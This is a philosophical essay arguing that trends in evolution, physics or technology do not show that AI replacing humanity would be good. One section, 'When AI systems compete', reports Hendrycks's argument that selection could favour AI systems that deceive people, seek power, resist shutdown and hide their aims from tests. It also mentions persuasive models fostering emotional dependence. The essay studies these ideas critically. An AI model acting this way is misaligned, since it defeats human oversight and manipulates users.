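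By this standard, today's largest AI models are hardly designed, since engineers understand so little of how they work. Sutton can reply that better understood systems will replace them. But if the most capable machines keep coming from training that nobody understands, his fourth stage will not have arrived in the form he describes. Replication hasn't become less important either, since a program is easier to copy than any animal.

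The four stages also have no single mechanism. Gravity makes stars, natural selection shapes living things, and engineers make machines. Dust often stays dust, and only one of the Sun's eight planets is known to have life. Like the series of trilobite, fish and ape that Gould criticized, the sequence includes only the most complex thing from each period.

Sutton never says that the universe intends any of this. In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, he says only that AI "can be viewed" as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, and that if so, people should embrace it with courage and pride. He told Patel that we can choose whether to regard the machines as our offspring or be horrified by them. He is therefore adding his own attitude to the pattern he describes. Those who want a "worthy successor" to humanity at least ask what the machines would have to be like to be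 worthy.

### From heat to a duty

The effective accelerationists, who usually write "e/acc", try to get the direction from physics. The movement began online in 2022. One of its founders was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Its early manifesto, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, speaks of following the "will of the universe" and cites the physicist Jeremy England. Its argument is roughly this:

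1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to arrange itself so that it absorbs the energy and gives it off as heat.
2. Living things are arrangements of this kind.
3. Intelligent beings find and use more energy than others, so physics favours intelligence.
4. We should therefore speed up the development of AI.

England calls the first step "dissipative adaptation". It starts from a well-established result about systems at a temperature *T*. If a system gives off heat *Q* along some path from state A to state B, then

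$$\frac{P(A \to B)}{P(B \to A)} = e^{Q/kT}$$

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and the lower probability is that of the same path run backwards. If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Changes that give off a lot of heat are therefore hard to undo. If a clump of molecules happens to absorb energy from outside, rearranges itself and sheds the energy as heat, it will probably not go back. After many such changes the clump may look well suited to absorbing that kind of energy, although nothing selected it for this.

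The equation compares a path with its own reverse, not with other paths. A boulder that has rolled into a valley won't roll back up, but we can't infer from this which of two valleys it would roll into. When England compares two possible outcomes, the answer also depends on how much energy each state holds and how easily the system can reach it. So his theory does not imply that matter always moves toward whatever gives off the most heat. In 2021 he and his colleagues reported that a swarm of small flapping robots tended to settle into the patterns in which the flapping disturbed them least.

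The second step is a reasonable hypothesis about how life might have begun, but England's work doesn't establish the third, because it contains no term for intelligence. Wildfires and hurricanes also dissipate energy, without any intelligence. According to Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, while civilization uses about 19. A lifeless planet would also turn most of its sunlight into heat. Even if dissipation were the universe's main purpose, human civilization would contribute little to it.

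England's work doesn't establish the fourth step either, and no further experiment could, because the probability that matter will behave in a certain way doesn't give people a duty to do anything. The effective accelerationists need a separate premise that more intelligence, or more use of energy, is good. Some of them argue for one by pointing to the cures and wealth they expect from AI, but that argument would be just as strong if the thermodynamics were wrong.

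### Does energy use measure intelligence?

Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist at Harvard, offers a more careful physical pattern. He measures the complexity of a system by its energy rate density, the energy that flows through it per second for each unit of its mass:

$$\Phi_m = \frac{\text{power}}{\text{mass}}$$

The Sun gives off an enormous amount of energy, but it is so massive that each kilogram contributes only about a fifth of a milliwatt. A resting person produces more than a watt per kilogram, several thousand times as much. Chaisson gives these values, converted here to watts per kilogram:

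| System | Energy rate density |
|---|---|
| Galaxies and stars | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| Plants and animals | 0.1 to 10 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 4 |
| Early farmers | 10 |
| Industrial societies of about 200 years ago | 30 |
| People today, world average | 50 |
| People today, developed countries | 200 |
| Commercial airliners | 1,000 |
| Military jets | 10,000 |

The rise is striking, and the systems appeared in roughly this order. But Chaisson warns that the quantity is not necessarily a measure of intelligence, and his figures for computers support this. The Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s comes to 32 watts per kilogram and a phone from 2010 to about 30, although by his account the phone is roughly a hundred times as fast. A human brain, with 20 watts and 1.35 kilograms, comes to about 15, which is below a laptop and far below a jet. A 50-gram candle burns at around 70 watts, or 1,400 per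 kilogram, so by this measure it is almost a hundred times as complex as a human brain.

The measure works no better for comparing animals. Small animals burn energy faster for their weight, so a resting mouse uses about seven times as much per kilogram as a resting human. Making a computer more energy-efficient without making it lighter lowers its score, even if it does the same computations.

The figures for societies have another problem. Chaisson counts the energy that people use in cars, factories and heating, but divides it by the mass of their bodies alone. For computers and aircraft, he divides by the mass of the machine. A 2020 estimate put the mass of everything people have built at about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dividing civilization's 19 terawatts by that mass gives about 0.017 watts per kilogram, which is lower than his range for plants.

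Energy rate density may be a poor guide even to complexity. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, Chaisson (2014) rejects gene counts partly because they give absurd rankings, with about 57,000 genes for an apple and 22,300 for a human. By the same reasoning, the mouse and the candle should count against energy rate density. If he answers that whatever has the higher density is more complex, the claim that complexity has risen becomes true by definition.

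Chaisson firmly denies that the rise has a purpose. He calls the path that led to humans aimless and meandering, and says the arrow in his diagram of cosmic history points at nothing in particular. He also notes that such rises usually level off, and thinks those of engines and aircraft may already have done so. Yet when he asks whether people should halt the growth of machines, he answers that, given the rising curves, "we should not, indeed could not". His data don't show that people would be unable to halt it, since he expects other curves to flatten, and no curve alone can show what people should do.

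### A merger rather than a replacement

Another group of scientists compares AI to the moments when separate living things combined into a new one. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called these events major evolutionary transitions. In 1995 they listed eight, including the joining of genes into chromosomes, the first complex cells, the first animals and plants, insect colonies with sterile workers, and human societies with language. The complex cell is the standard example. About two billion years ago, one microbe began living inside another. Its descendants became the mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy and can no longer live outside them.

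Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, describes three features of such transitions in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). Things that used to replicate independently come to replicate only as part of a larger whole. They divide the work among themselves, and new ways to store and pass on information appear. He counts farming, cities and industry as transitions too, and thinks AI may be the next one.

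Agüera y Arcas's main evidence is that people and technology have come to depend on each other. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, can walk into the jungle with nothing and come out three days later with baskets of food, while most New Yorkers would starve. A weapon that destroyed all electronics would have done limited harm in the United States of 1924 but would cause mass death today. AI in turn depends on people for electricity, chips and the culture it learns from. He therefore expects partnership between people and AI. He also points out that older forms of life usually survived these transitions, and that bacteria still exist two billion years after the first complex cells.

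But dependence alone doesn't satisfy the first of the three conditions. New Yorkers need the city to live, but they have children the same way the Pirahã do, and New York has no offspring. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg are stricter about this. In the opening of their 2025 *PNAS* article, quoted in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025), they argue that people and AI could come to function as one unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see, such as AI's influence on whom people meet and which jobs they get, and calls the idea speculative.

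For selection to act on a human–AI pair, pairs have to differ from each other, reproduce, and pass their differences on. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers three ways this might come about:

- A lasting AI system could change which people have children, without reproducing itself. Rainey thinks that this would fall short of a transition.
- AI systems could reproduce and evolve on their own, and then form partnerships with people, as the two microbes did.
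- Children could inherit AI systems from their parents. In his simplest example, society gives each child an AI derived from the ones that the parents used.

The third route doesn't require machines that can build other machines. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, notes that copying the parents' algorithms to the child's device would be enough. This is also the route people could most easily observe. If children who inherited an AI from their parents had more surviving children of their own, and this advantage depended on what their particular AI had learned, selection would be acting on the human and AI as a pair.

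At present this seems unlikely. A human generation lasts 25 years or more, but AI companies replace their models within months, so an inherited model would be obsolete before the child could use it. Hundreds of millions of people also share the same few products, which leaves little difference between pairs for selection to act on. Personal records and settings, which Rainey also has in mind, could last longer than the model and differ more, but so far they are more like keepsakes than genes.

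Rainey suggests that businesses might get there sooner. If an AI system stored a company's routines and knowledge, someone could copy the system to a new site and recruit new staff around it, producing something like an offspring. Competition would then favour the businesses that copied themselves best, and these would tend to keep the employees who followed the system's instructions.

That example is a good reason to be wary of the word "merger". The microbe that became the mitochondrion lost nearly all of its genes, and the other partner's line came to control the cell. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate, and that having created the AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried. He told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since the parts lost their autonomy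 in past transitions but formed more complex and stable kinds of organization. Such a change might benefit the whole without benefiting its parts, and it isn't clear that the whole would have a mind to enjoy the benefit. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what else a human–AI composite would need before it had a mind of its own, since selection on the pair wouldn't guarantee one.

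Rainey and Hochberg think that governments and institutions will largely decide whether this merger happens. They do not claim that evolution aims at it or that it is inevitable. Their prediction also depends on people and machines needing each other. If machines learn to mine, build and repair without people, they will no longer need us, and Moravec's account, in which machines replace people, will be the better guide.

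## Does the direction of evolution or technology tell us what is good?

Suppose all the doubts about the trend turned out to be mistaken, and the universe really did tend toward greater intelligence. Many people would feel that we should then help it along. Written out, their argument is very short:

1. The universe tends toward greater intelligence.
2. Therefore, we ought to promote greater intelligence.

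The premise describes what happens, while the conclusion is about what people should do, so someone can accept the premise and reject the conclusion without contradiction. The philosopher David Hume complained about steps like this in a 1740 passage of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He had noticed that writers on morality begin with what is true of God or human affairs, then suddenly turn to what ought to be true. Since "ought" introduces something new, he thought they should explain where it came from.

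The argument would be valid if we added the premise that we ought to promote whatever the universe tends toward. But this is a claim about value, and no fossil or benchmark score could confirm it.

Facts still matter to what we should do, despite Hume's gap. The fact that a mushroom is poisonous is an excellent reason not to serve it to guests, but only because we already think we shouldn't poison them. People rarely state that premise because nobody disputes it. The argument about intelligence also relies on an unstated premise, but that premise is what people disagree about.

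Some philosophers think there are exceptions to Hume's rule. In 1964 John Searle argued that if Jones says "I promise to pay Smith five dollars", it follows that Jones ought to pay. Critics reply that this assumes people ought to keep their promises. Even if Searle is right, his example depends on a human practice in which saying certain words creates an obligation. Evolution and technology can move in a direction without anyone having promised to follow it, so his example doesn't show that we ought to.

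### A duty to increase entropy

A good way to test the extra premise is to apply it to a different tendency. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless for doing work. In an isolated system it practically never falls, and the evidence for this is far better than the evidence for any trend in intelligence. If a kilogram of ice melts in a room at 20 degrees, it takes in about 334,000 joules of heat, *Q*, and the total entropy of the ice and the room rises by

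$$\Delta S = \frac{Q}{T_{\text{ice}}} - \frac{Q}{T_{\text{room}}} \approx 83 \text{ joules per kelvin}$$

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Apart from perhaps a few effective accelerationists, nobody thinks that this makes the world better, or that we have a duty to melt more ice. Nor does anyone infer from the extinction of most species that we ought to finish off the rest.

Someone could reply that entropy doesn't need our help because it will rise whatever we do. But people who believe that superintelligence is inevitable have to say the same about intelligence. A better reply is that we only have a duty to promote tendencies toward something valuable. That is sensible, but it means that a tendency alone doesn't create a duty. We would first have to know whether greater intelligence is valuable, and once we knew that, the tendency would give us no further reason to promote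 it.

### What Spencer left out

G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the best-known attack on the idea that evolution shows us where we ought to go. The attack makes a simple charge against Herbert Spencer, its main target, and a much more ambitious one against anyone who tries to define "good".

The chapter *Naturalistic Ethics* argues that Spencer treated "more evolved" as if it meant "better". He spent two chapters arguing that conduct becomes less warlike and more cooperative in the later stages of its evolution, then announced that such conduct gains "ethical sanction". He had shown, at most, that cooperation came later, and had given no argument that it was better. This is easy to miss because most of us already agree that cooperation is better than war.

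Moore admits that Spencer's language is too loose to prove that he thought "better" and "more evolved" meant the same. Elsewhere Spencer says that life is good if it brings more pleasure than pain, and that more evolved conduct is better because it produces more life. Moore replies that if pleasure is the only good, more life isn't always better. A population of 1,000 with 10 units of surplus pleasure per person has 10,000 units in total, while a population of 100,000 with a twentieth of a unit per person has only 5,000, so the smaller population would be better by Spencer's own standard. Similarly, anyone who wants more intelligence because it makes people happier should want less of it wherever less would make them happier.

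Moore also thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" encouraged the swap, though it means only the survival of those fittest to survive. Some of his contemporaries supposed that Europeans were displacing Native Americans because Europeans were a higher race. Moore commented, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us." If machines one day displaced people, that too would show only that the machines were better at surviving.

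### The open question

Moore's more ambitious charge is the open-question argument, which he sets out in the book's first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*. If "good" meant "more evolved", anyone who understood the question of whether what is more evolved is good would know the answer, just as anyone who understands the words knows that bachelors are unmarried. But people who understand the question disagree about it, so the two expressions can't mean the same thing.

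Moore thought this would work against any definition of "good". Suppose it meant "what we desire to desire". We could still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something, and we would not be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. He concluded that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, some philosophers still build on this argument while others dismiss it as crudely fallacious. Many of its critics are ethical naturalists, who think goodness is part of the natural world. Their usual example is water. People used the word for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry, so they could sensibly have asked whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Goodness might likewise be some natural property, even if the word "good" doesn't mean that property.

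This is a strong objection to Moore, but it doesn't show that Spencer was right. Chemists had to show that the structure of H₂O explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does. Similarly, to show that goodness is intelligence, someone would have to explain the things we already recognize as good in terms of intelligence. That seems unlikely to work, because a kind act by a person of average intelligence is good and a brilliantly planned massacre is not. Even if goodness is a natural property, Spencer never showed that more evolved conduct has more of it.

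Moore accepts that people can connect evolution and ethics without committing a fallacy. They may believe, for example, that evolution has in fact produced better and better forms of life, but like any claim of progress, this requires a standard of "better" from somewhere else. They may also treat evolution as a *sign* of what is good, because the two tend to go together. But they can only check that the two go together if they already know what is good, in which case they hardly need the sign.

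A more modest view is that we can learn from evolution what is possible and how to achieve it. This view is the most useful for engineers, who may learn something about building minds from how brains evolved, but it doesn't settle whether they should build them.

Moore also anticipated Popper's point about trends. He argued that the rise from "lower" to "higher" forms depended on conditions on Earth, and that under different conditions the same laws of nature could lead back to "lower" ones.

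### Morality as resistance

T. H. Huxley had defended Darwin's theory in public more energetically than anyone else in Britain. But in his 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*, he denied that people could learn from the theory how to live. Andrew Seth wrote in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* that this conclusion, coming from such a champion of evolution, looked rather like a retraction.

Huxley accepted that our moral feelings evolved, but he argued that our immoral ones did too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Knowing how both evolved therefore gives us no reason to prefer either. He also warned against taking "fittest" to mean "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and the microscopic algae that turn snow red.

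Huxley went further than Moore, because he thought morality often requires people to oppose the evolutionary process that made them. Ruthlessness and cunning helped our ancestors survive, but people living in societies punish the same traits as crimes. The struggle for existence rewards those who push others aside, whereas morality requires people to help each other, and so aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". A doctor who keeps a premature baby alive is doing this. Huxley concluded that a society makes ethical progress by combating what he called the cosmic process, rather than imitating it or running away from it.

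One objection is that people are part of nature, so whatever they do is part of the cosmic process and cannot oppose it. Huxley answered this in a note to the lecture by pointing to the governor of a steam engine, which is part of the engine but still keeps it from running too fast.

In 1898 the American philosopher John Dewey responded with a lecture also called *Evolution and Ethics*. He thought Huxley had separated ethics from evolution too sharply. What counts as fit depends on the environment, and for people the environment includes other people, laws and expectations. A violent man may be poorly adapted to life in a city, so a society that restrains him is not working against selection.

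Dewey's objection may well be right, but it makes "follow evolution" even less useful as advice. If laws, hospitals and treaties are all part of evolution, then an international ban on superintelligence would be too. Someone who says we must not interfere with evolution cannot show that our interference isn't its next stage.

### Goodness of a kind

Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) gives perhaps the best case for finding standards of value in nature. An oak needs deep, sturdy roots, so an oak with shallow ones is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective too. These judgements seem factual, but they are also evaluations. Foot argues that moral judgements have the same structure. Human beings depend on cooperation and can't get it by force alone, so they need to be able to trust each other's promises. On her view, someone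 who breaks promises whenever it benefits them is therefore defective as a human being.

If Foot is right, some facts about living things do have consequences for how they should be. But it is hard to see how such facts could give us a goal beyond our species, because her standards come from the way of life of a particular kind of creature. By those standards, a deer is defective if it can't run but not if it can't do algebra, and deer haven't failed by never evolving into something cleverer. Foot also distinguishes her sense of function from the biologist's. She asks what part a feature plays in the life of the species now, and does not measure the species by where its evolution is heading.

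A supporter of succession could say that curiosity and invention are as typical of people as hunting in packs is of wolves, so people who build superior minds are living well as humans. This might justify a good deal of research. But the standard would still be a good human life, and it would be odd to meet it by ending human life. A Pacific salmon dies after spawning, and on Foot's view this does not make it defective, but its offspring are salmon, whereas the minds that succeeded us would not be human.

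The supporter could instead say that advanced machines will have their own way of life, and that some of them would be excellent examples of their kind by that standard. That may be true, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to build them, just as the fact that a healthy tapeworm is an excellent example of its kind doesn't give anyone a reason to make more tapeworms.

### A universe that aims at value

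The philosopher Thomas Nagel would reject the idea that the universe merely happens to have tendencies. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he argues that standard evolutionary theory cannot explain consciousness, reason or our ability to recognize value. He suggests that there may be teleological laws without a designer behind them. Under ordinary physical laws, a system's next state depends only on its present state. Teleological laws would also make some next states more likely because they lead to outcomes such as life and minds.

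Nagel's argument about value responds to the philosopher Sharon Street. Street points out that evolution shaped our moral attitudes because they helped our ancestors to reproduce. She argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if these attitudes also matched moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, and concludes that there are no such truths. Nagel agrees that such truths conflict with the standard account of evolution. But he is more confident that pain really is bad than that this account is complete, so he thinks the account must be missing something.

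Nagel begins with the conviction that some things are good or bad, and infers something about the universe from it. Hume could not object to that, but it doesn't support anyone who wants to argue that something is good because the universe is heading toward it.

Philip Goff's *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023) begins with physics. When hydrogen fuses into helium, about 0.7 per cent of its mass turns into energy. This figure depends on the strength of the force inside atomic nuclei. By a common estimate, the universe would contain only hydrogen if the figure were 0.6 per cent, and almost no hydrogen if it were 0.8 per cent. Several other constants also seem to lie in the narrow range that permits life. Goff thinks the best explanation is that the constants have these values because they allow something valuable to exist. One of his proposals is that the universe itself is conscious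 and has aims.

We can write his reasoning as a comparison between two hypotheses, *V* for a universe that aims at value and *C* for one whose constants are a matter of chance. If *F* is the fact that the constants permit life, then

$$\frac{P(V \mid F)}{P(C \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid V)}{P(F \mid C)} \times \frac{P(V)}{P(C)}$$

Suppose a universe that aims at value has a 50 per cent chance of permitting life, and a chance universe has one in a million. Then the discovery that the physical constants permit life multiplies the odds in favour of a universe that aims at value, relative to a chance universe, by half a million. But the 50 per cent figure assumes that life is valuable. Someone who thought that the best universe would be an empty one, because it would contain no suffering, would put the figure close to zero and would have to count the same constants as evidence against a universe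 that aims at value.

Goff's evidence can't single out superintelligence as the universe's purpose, even if we set aside other objections, such as the possibility that many universes exist and we are naturally in one that permits life. Constants that allow chemistry allow mice as well as people and machines, and nothing about nuclear fusion shows which of them the universe was for.

### When AI systems compete

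A process that makes AI systems more intelligent may also give them other traits. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that these traits will probably be bad. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. AI systems already come in many versions, companies copy and modify the successful ones, and customers abandon the rest.

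Hendrycks imagines two companies. One tells its AI agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first one's options and a few more, so it will sometimes earn more, and competitors will then copy it. Hendrycks expects that, over many generations, the most successful systems will deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off, even if no engineer wants this. His answer, much like Huxley's, is that people should work against the selection. He proposes designing the motives of AI systems carefully, constraining what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

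Selfish AI systems would need only a small advantage to outnumber the others. If 1 per cent of systems are selfish at first, and they produce 5 per cent more copies in each round than the others, they become the majority after 95 rounds and exceed 99 per cent after 189.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, yet most breeds are friendly, because people decide which dogs reproduce and rarely choose the ones that bite. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. A population bred by people is domesticated and tends to have the traits they want. If it escapes and reproduces without them, it becomes feral, and blind selection takes over again. By this criterion today's AI systems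 are domesticated, since GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other programs in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies need not undermine the breeders' control. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed hard, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish them. They admit that the comparison is limited, since AI has far more uses than an aeroplane, and so more ways to go wrong, and engineers understand its inner workings much less well. But breeders shaped dogs and wheat for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe, since people breed some dogs to fight, and an army could do the same with AI.

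In the calculation above, people who removed 10 per cent of the selfish systems in each round would reduce them to about one in 21,000 after 95 rounds. If they removed only 4 per cent, the selfish systems would still slowly take over. The break-even point is a little under 5 per cent. The dispute is therefore largely about whether people can detect selfish systems fast enough.

That is harder if an AI understands how people select AIs, because it might hide its aims and behave well during the tests. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so deception can't explain how selfishness arose. This is true, but selection never explains where a trait first comes from. In Ayala's example, some bacteria became resistant to streptomycin by chance, and the drug then killed the others. If training occasionally produces systems that hide their aims, tests that catch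 only those that hide them badly could similarly favor those that hide them well. Boudry and Friederich fairly point out that nobody has shown that this would build up over many generations.

They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems went feral and competed to survive, and they consider it a grave danger. The disagreement is now about how close that is. In *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in *PNAS*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without them. They think AI capable of genuine Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they also warn that it could be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that cutting-edge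 AI development techniques still fit the breeder scenario. Developers use some of them to vary and select prompts or whole models over many rounds, but people set the benchmarks and decide what gets copied.

Neither side treats an outcome as good just because selection produced it. Both expect the outcome to be terrible in the feral case. In the domesticated case it can be good, but only if the breeders choose good traits, and breeding for a trait doesn't show them that it is good.

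Boudry and Friederich also speculate that blind selection may matter less as intelligence grows, because superintelligent systems would plan their own development rather than leave it to trial and error. The direction of that development would then depend on what those systems wanted, and they could want the wrong things.

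## Is more intelligence good in itself, even if machines replace people?

Health is worth promoting even though nobody thinks the universe is heading toward it. Greater intelligence might be worth promoting too, wherever evolution and technology are going. It helps people cure diseases, though it also helps them design weapons. Philosophers call this kind of usefulness instrumental value, the value something has because of what it brings about. Happiness seems to have intrinsic value, meaning it is good for its own sake.

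Whether intelligence has intrinsic or only instrumental value matters for what Sutton calls succession. If its value is only instrumental, machines that surpass us are good only if they benefit someone, but if it is intrinsic, a universe of brilliant machines could be an improvement even if it left every human worse off.

### A universe with nobody in it

In *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore, the critic of Spencer, tests whether a thing has intrinsic value by imagining that it exists entirely alone and judging whether its existence is good. He compares two worlds that nobody will ever see, one as beautiful as we can imagine and the other a heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. By the last chapter, he had concluded that beauty which nobody perceives is worth so little that we can ignore it. In *Ethics* (1912), he held that nothing is intrinsically good unless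 it includes some consciousness.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines an economy of competing machines, far more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which nobody is conscious. He calls it a "Disneyland without children". The machines would be highly intelligent by the usual definition, because they could achieve goals without feeling anything. They might prove theorems that no human could follow and build cities on a thousand planets, but nobody would be there to enjoy any of it, and it is hard to say what would be good about it.

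It is difficult to imagine a magnificent proof without also imagining somebody who admires it, which may be why some people still feel that the proof is better than nothing. In this test, nobody is there to admire it. The proof is a pattern of electric charges in a chip, and it differs from other patterns mainly in that a mathematician would have admired it.

Moore knew that this test can miss some of a thing's value, because something worth little on its own can add a lot to something else, as salt does to soup. He thought knowledge was nearly worthless by itself but essential to the greatest goods, which for him were the appreciation of beauty and the love of other people. A fairer test of intelligence would compare two populations that are equally contented and alike in every other way, except that one understands music and the stars while the other understands little beyond its next meal.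 If the first is better, understanding has some value that contentment doesn't explain. But understanding requires somebody who understands, so this gives no support to Bostrom's economy of unconscious machines.

### How much should cleverness count?

Hedonists, who think pleasure is the only intrinsic good and pain the only intrinsic evil, would say the two populations are equally well off. The philosopher Roger Crisp illustrates the consequences of this view in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived to 77, or the life of an oyster, whose pleasure is very faint but can last as long as the soul likes. If Haydn enjoys 100 units of pleasure a year, his life contains 7,700. An oyster that enjoys a hundredth of a unit a year would exceed that total after 770,000 years.

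A hedonist who adds up pleasure would favour replacing people with machines only if the machines enjoyed themselves more, and would prefer stupid machines to clever ones if the stupid ones were happier. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such results by ranking intellectual pleasures above others, arguing that people who know both kinds prefer the intellectual ones, but this ranking means that something besides the amount of pleasure counts.

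Perfectionists value intelligence more highly, because they think the best life is one that develops certain capacities to a high degree, whether or not it is pleasant. Two of the capacities in Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) are forming well-grounded beliefs and carrying out one's aims. Hurka considers knowing a law that explains thousands of facts more valuable than knowing how many grains of sand are on a beach. A machine that understood more than any physicist and carried out larger plans than any government might therefore surpass people in both capacities.

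But Hurka bases the value of these capacities on human nature, which a machine doesn't have. A perfectionist can drop that basis and say that knowledge and achievement are good in any being. Another problem is that pure perfectionism gives pain no weight of its own, and under it a torturer who skilfully carries out an elaborate plan has achieved something good. Most people would want to add pleasure and moral virtue to the list of goods, as Hurka did in later work. The most intelligent machine might then not have the best life.

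Immanuel Kant began his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by denying that intelligence is good without qualification. He wrote that understanding and wit can be extremely harmful if the person who has them has a bad will. In his view, a being's special worth comes from its ability to govern itself by moral reasons. Kant did not restrict this to humans. Thirty years earlier he had even speculated that the inhabitants of the outer planets might look at Newton as we look at an ape. A machine that could govern itself by moral reasons would therefore deserve the same respect as a person.

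Greater intelligence would not make a being deserve more moral consideration. Kant distinguished things with a price, which we can replace with an equivalent, from beings with dignity, which have no equivalent. Dignity doesn't increase with intelligence, so a more intelligent being has no right to treat a less intelligent one as replaceable. This principle protects people who exist, but it is less clear that it requires anyone to have children, so it may not rule out humanity choosing to die out.

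### Would a better mind have better values?

Intelligence would have enormous instrumental value if it reliably made its owners good, but Bostrom denies that it must. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues for the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence could devote itself to curing diseases or to making as many paperclips as possible.

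The thesis almost follows from defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals are. It also concerns only what is possible. Engineers who train a system on human writing may still be much more likely to get one with roughly human values than one whose goal is to make paperclips.

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, argue that a better reasoner should find more truths in ethics, just as it does in mathematics. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a man who cares about his future pain except when it will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, and perhaps the wish to turn the planet into paperclips is too.

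Bostrom can accept all this. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal, and the man with the strange attitude to Tuesdays could be excellent at those. The realist can get from intelligence to goodness only if the machine both discovers that suffering is bad and cares about it. Hume thought reason alone can't make anyone care about anything, but Kant disagreed.

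Some evidence from human beings suggests that intelligence and moral reflection don't reliably make people behave better. The psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave intelligence tests to the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg. All of them scored above the average of 100, and several scored around 140. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust report that 60 per cent of the ethicists in their survey rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But the ethicists were about as likely as the professors outside philosophy to say they had eaten some at their last evening meal.

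A realist can fairly point out that people differ from each other in intelligence much less than a superintelligence would differ from people, and that arguments helped to end slavery. But those arguments worked on people who could already feel pity and shame, and a machine might feel neither.

People might also find it hard to tell whether a machine had discovered moral truths or had only become more convincing. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit (2025) warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He notes that some versions of ChatGPT 4o, a weak model by current standards, already persuaded users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights.

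Giving up moral realism doesn't help the case for letting machines replace people. If no moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, "better values" has to mean better by somebody's standards, and people have no obvious reason to prefer a machine's standards when they differ from their own.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

These doubts leave open whether we should make way for machines that are conscious, happy and kind. The philosopher Derek Shiller thinks we should. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) he argues from four premises:

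1. People will be able to create artificial minds with everything that matters morally in ours, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our worst traits.
3. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up too much ourselves, we should do it, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. The land, energy and effort that keep human beings alive could support artificial creatures with much better lives.

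He concludes that, once all this is possible, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race". Each generation could be much smaller than the last, without force or suicide, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He says this would be the good and decent thing for our species to do, but he doesn't claim that people must do it or that anyone should stop them from having children.

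Shiller's argument is about well-being, so he would have to prefer a happier design to a cleverer one. His argument gives little support to anyone who wants superintelligence for its own sake.

He assumes the first premise without fully defending it. He reasons that if artificial neurons do what natural ones do, a machine built from them should act as we do, and there would be considerable pressure to believe it has experiences like ours. But he also calls it very reasonable to hold that we could never know whether it does. This is a serious admission, because if we replaced people with machines we wrongly believed were conscious, we would create Bostrom's Disneyland.

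Suppose the successors would produce twenty times as much value as people if they were conscious, and none if they weren't. On average, replacement would then come out ahead as soon as the chance that they were conscious exceeded 5 per cent. Hardly anyone would accept a 95 per cent risk of an empty universe on those terms. Nor is there any hurry. If the successors could last a billion years, a thousand-year delay to study consciousness would cost a millionth of that time. (Humanity might destroy itself during the delay. At a risk of one in 10,000 per year, the chance of that would be almost 10 per cent. That is a good reason to reduce the risk, but a poor one for handing the planet to something that may feel nothing.)

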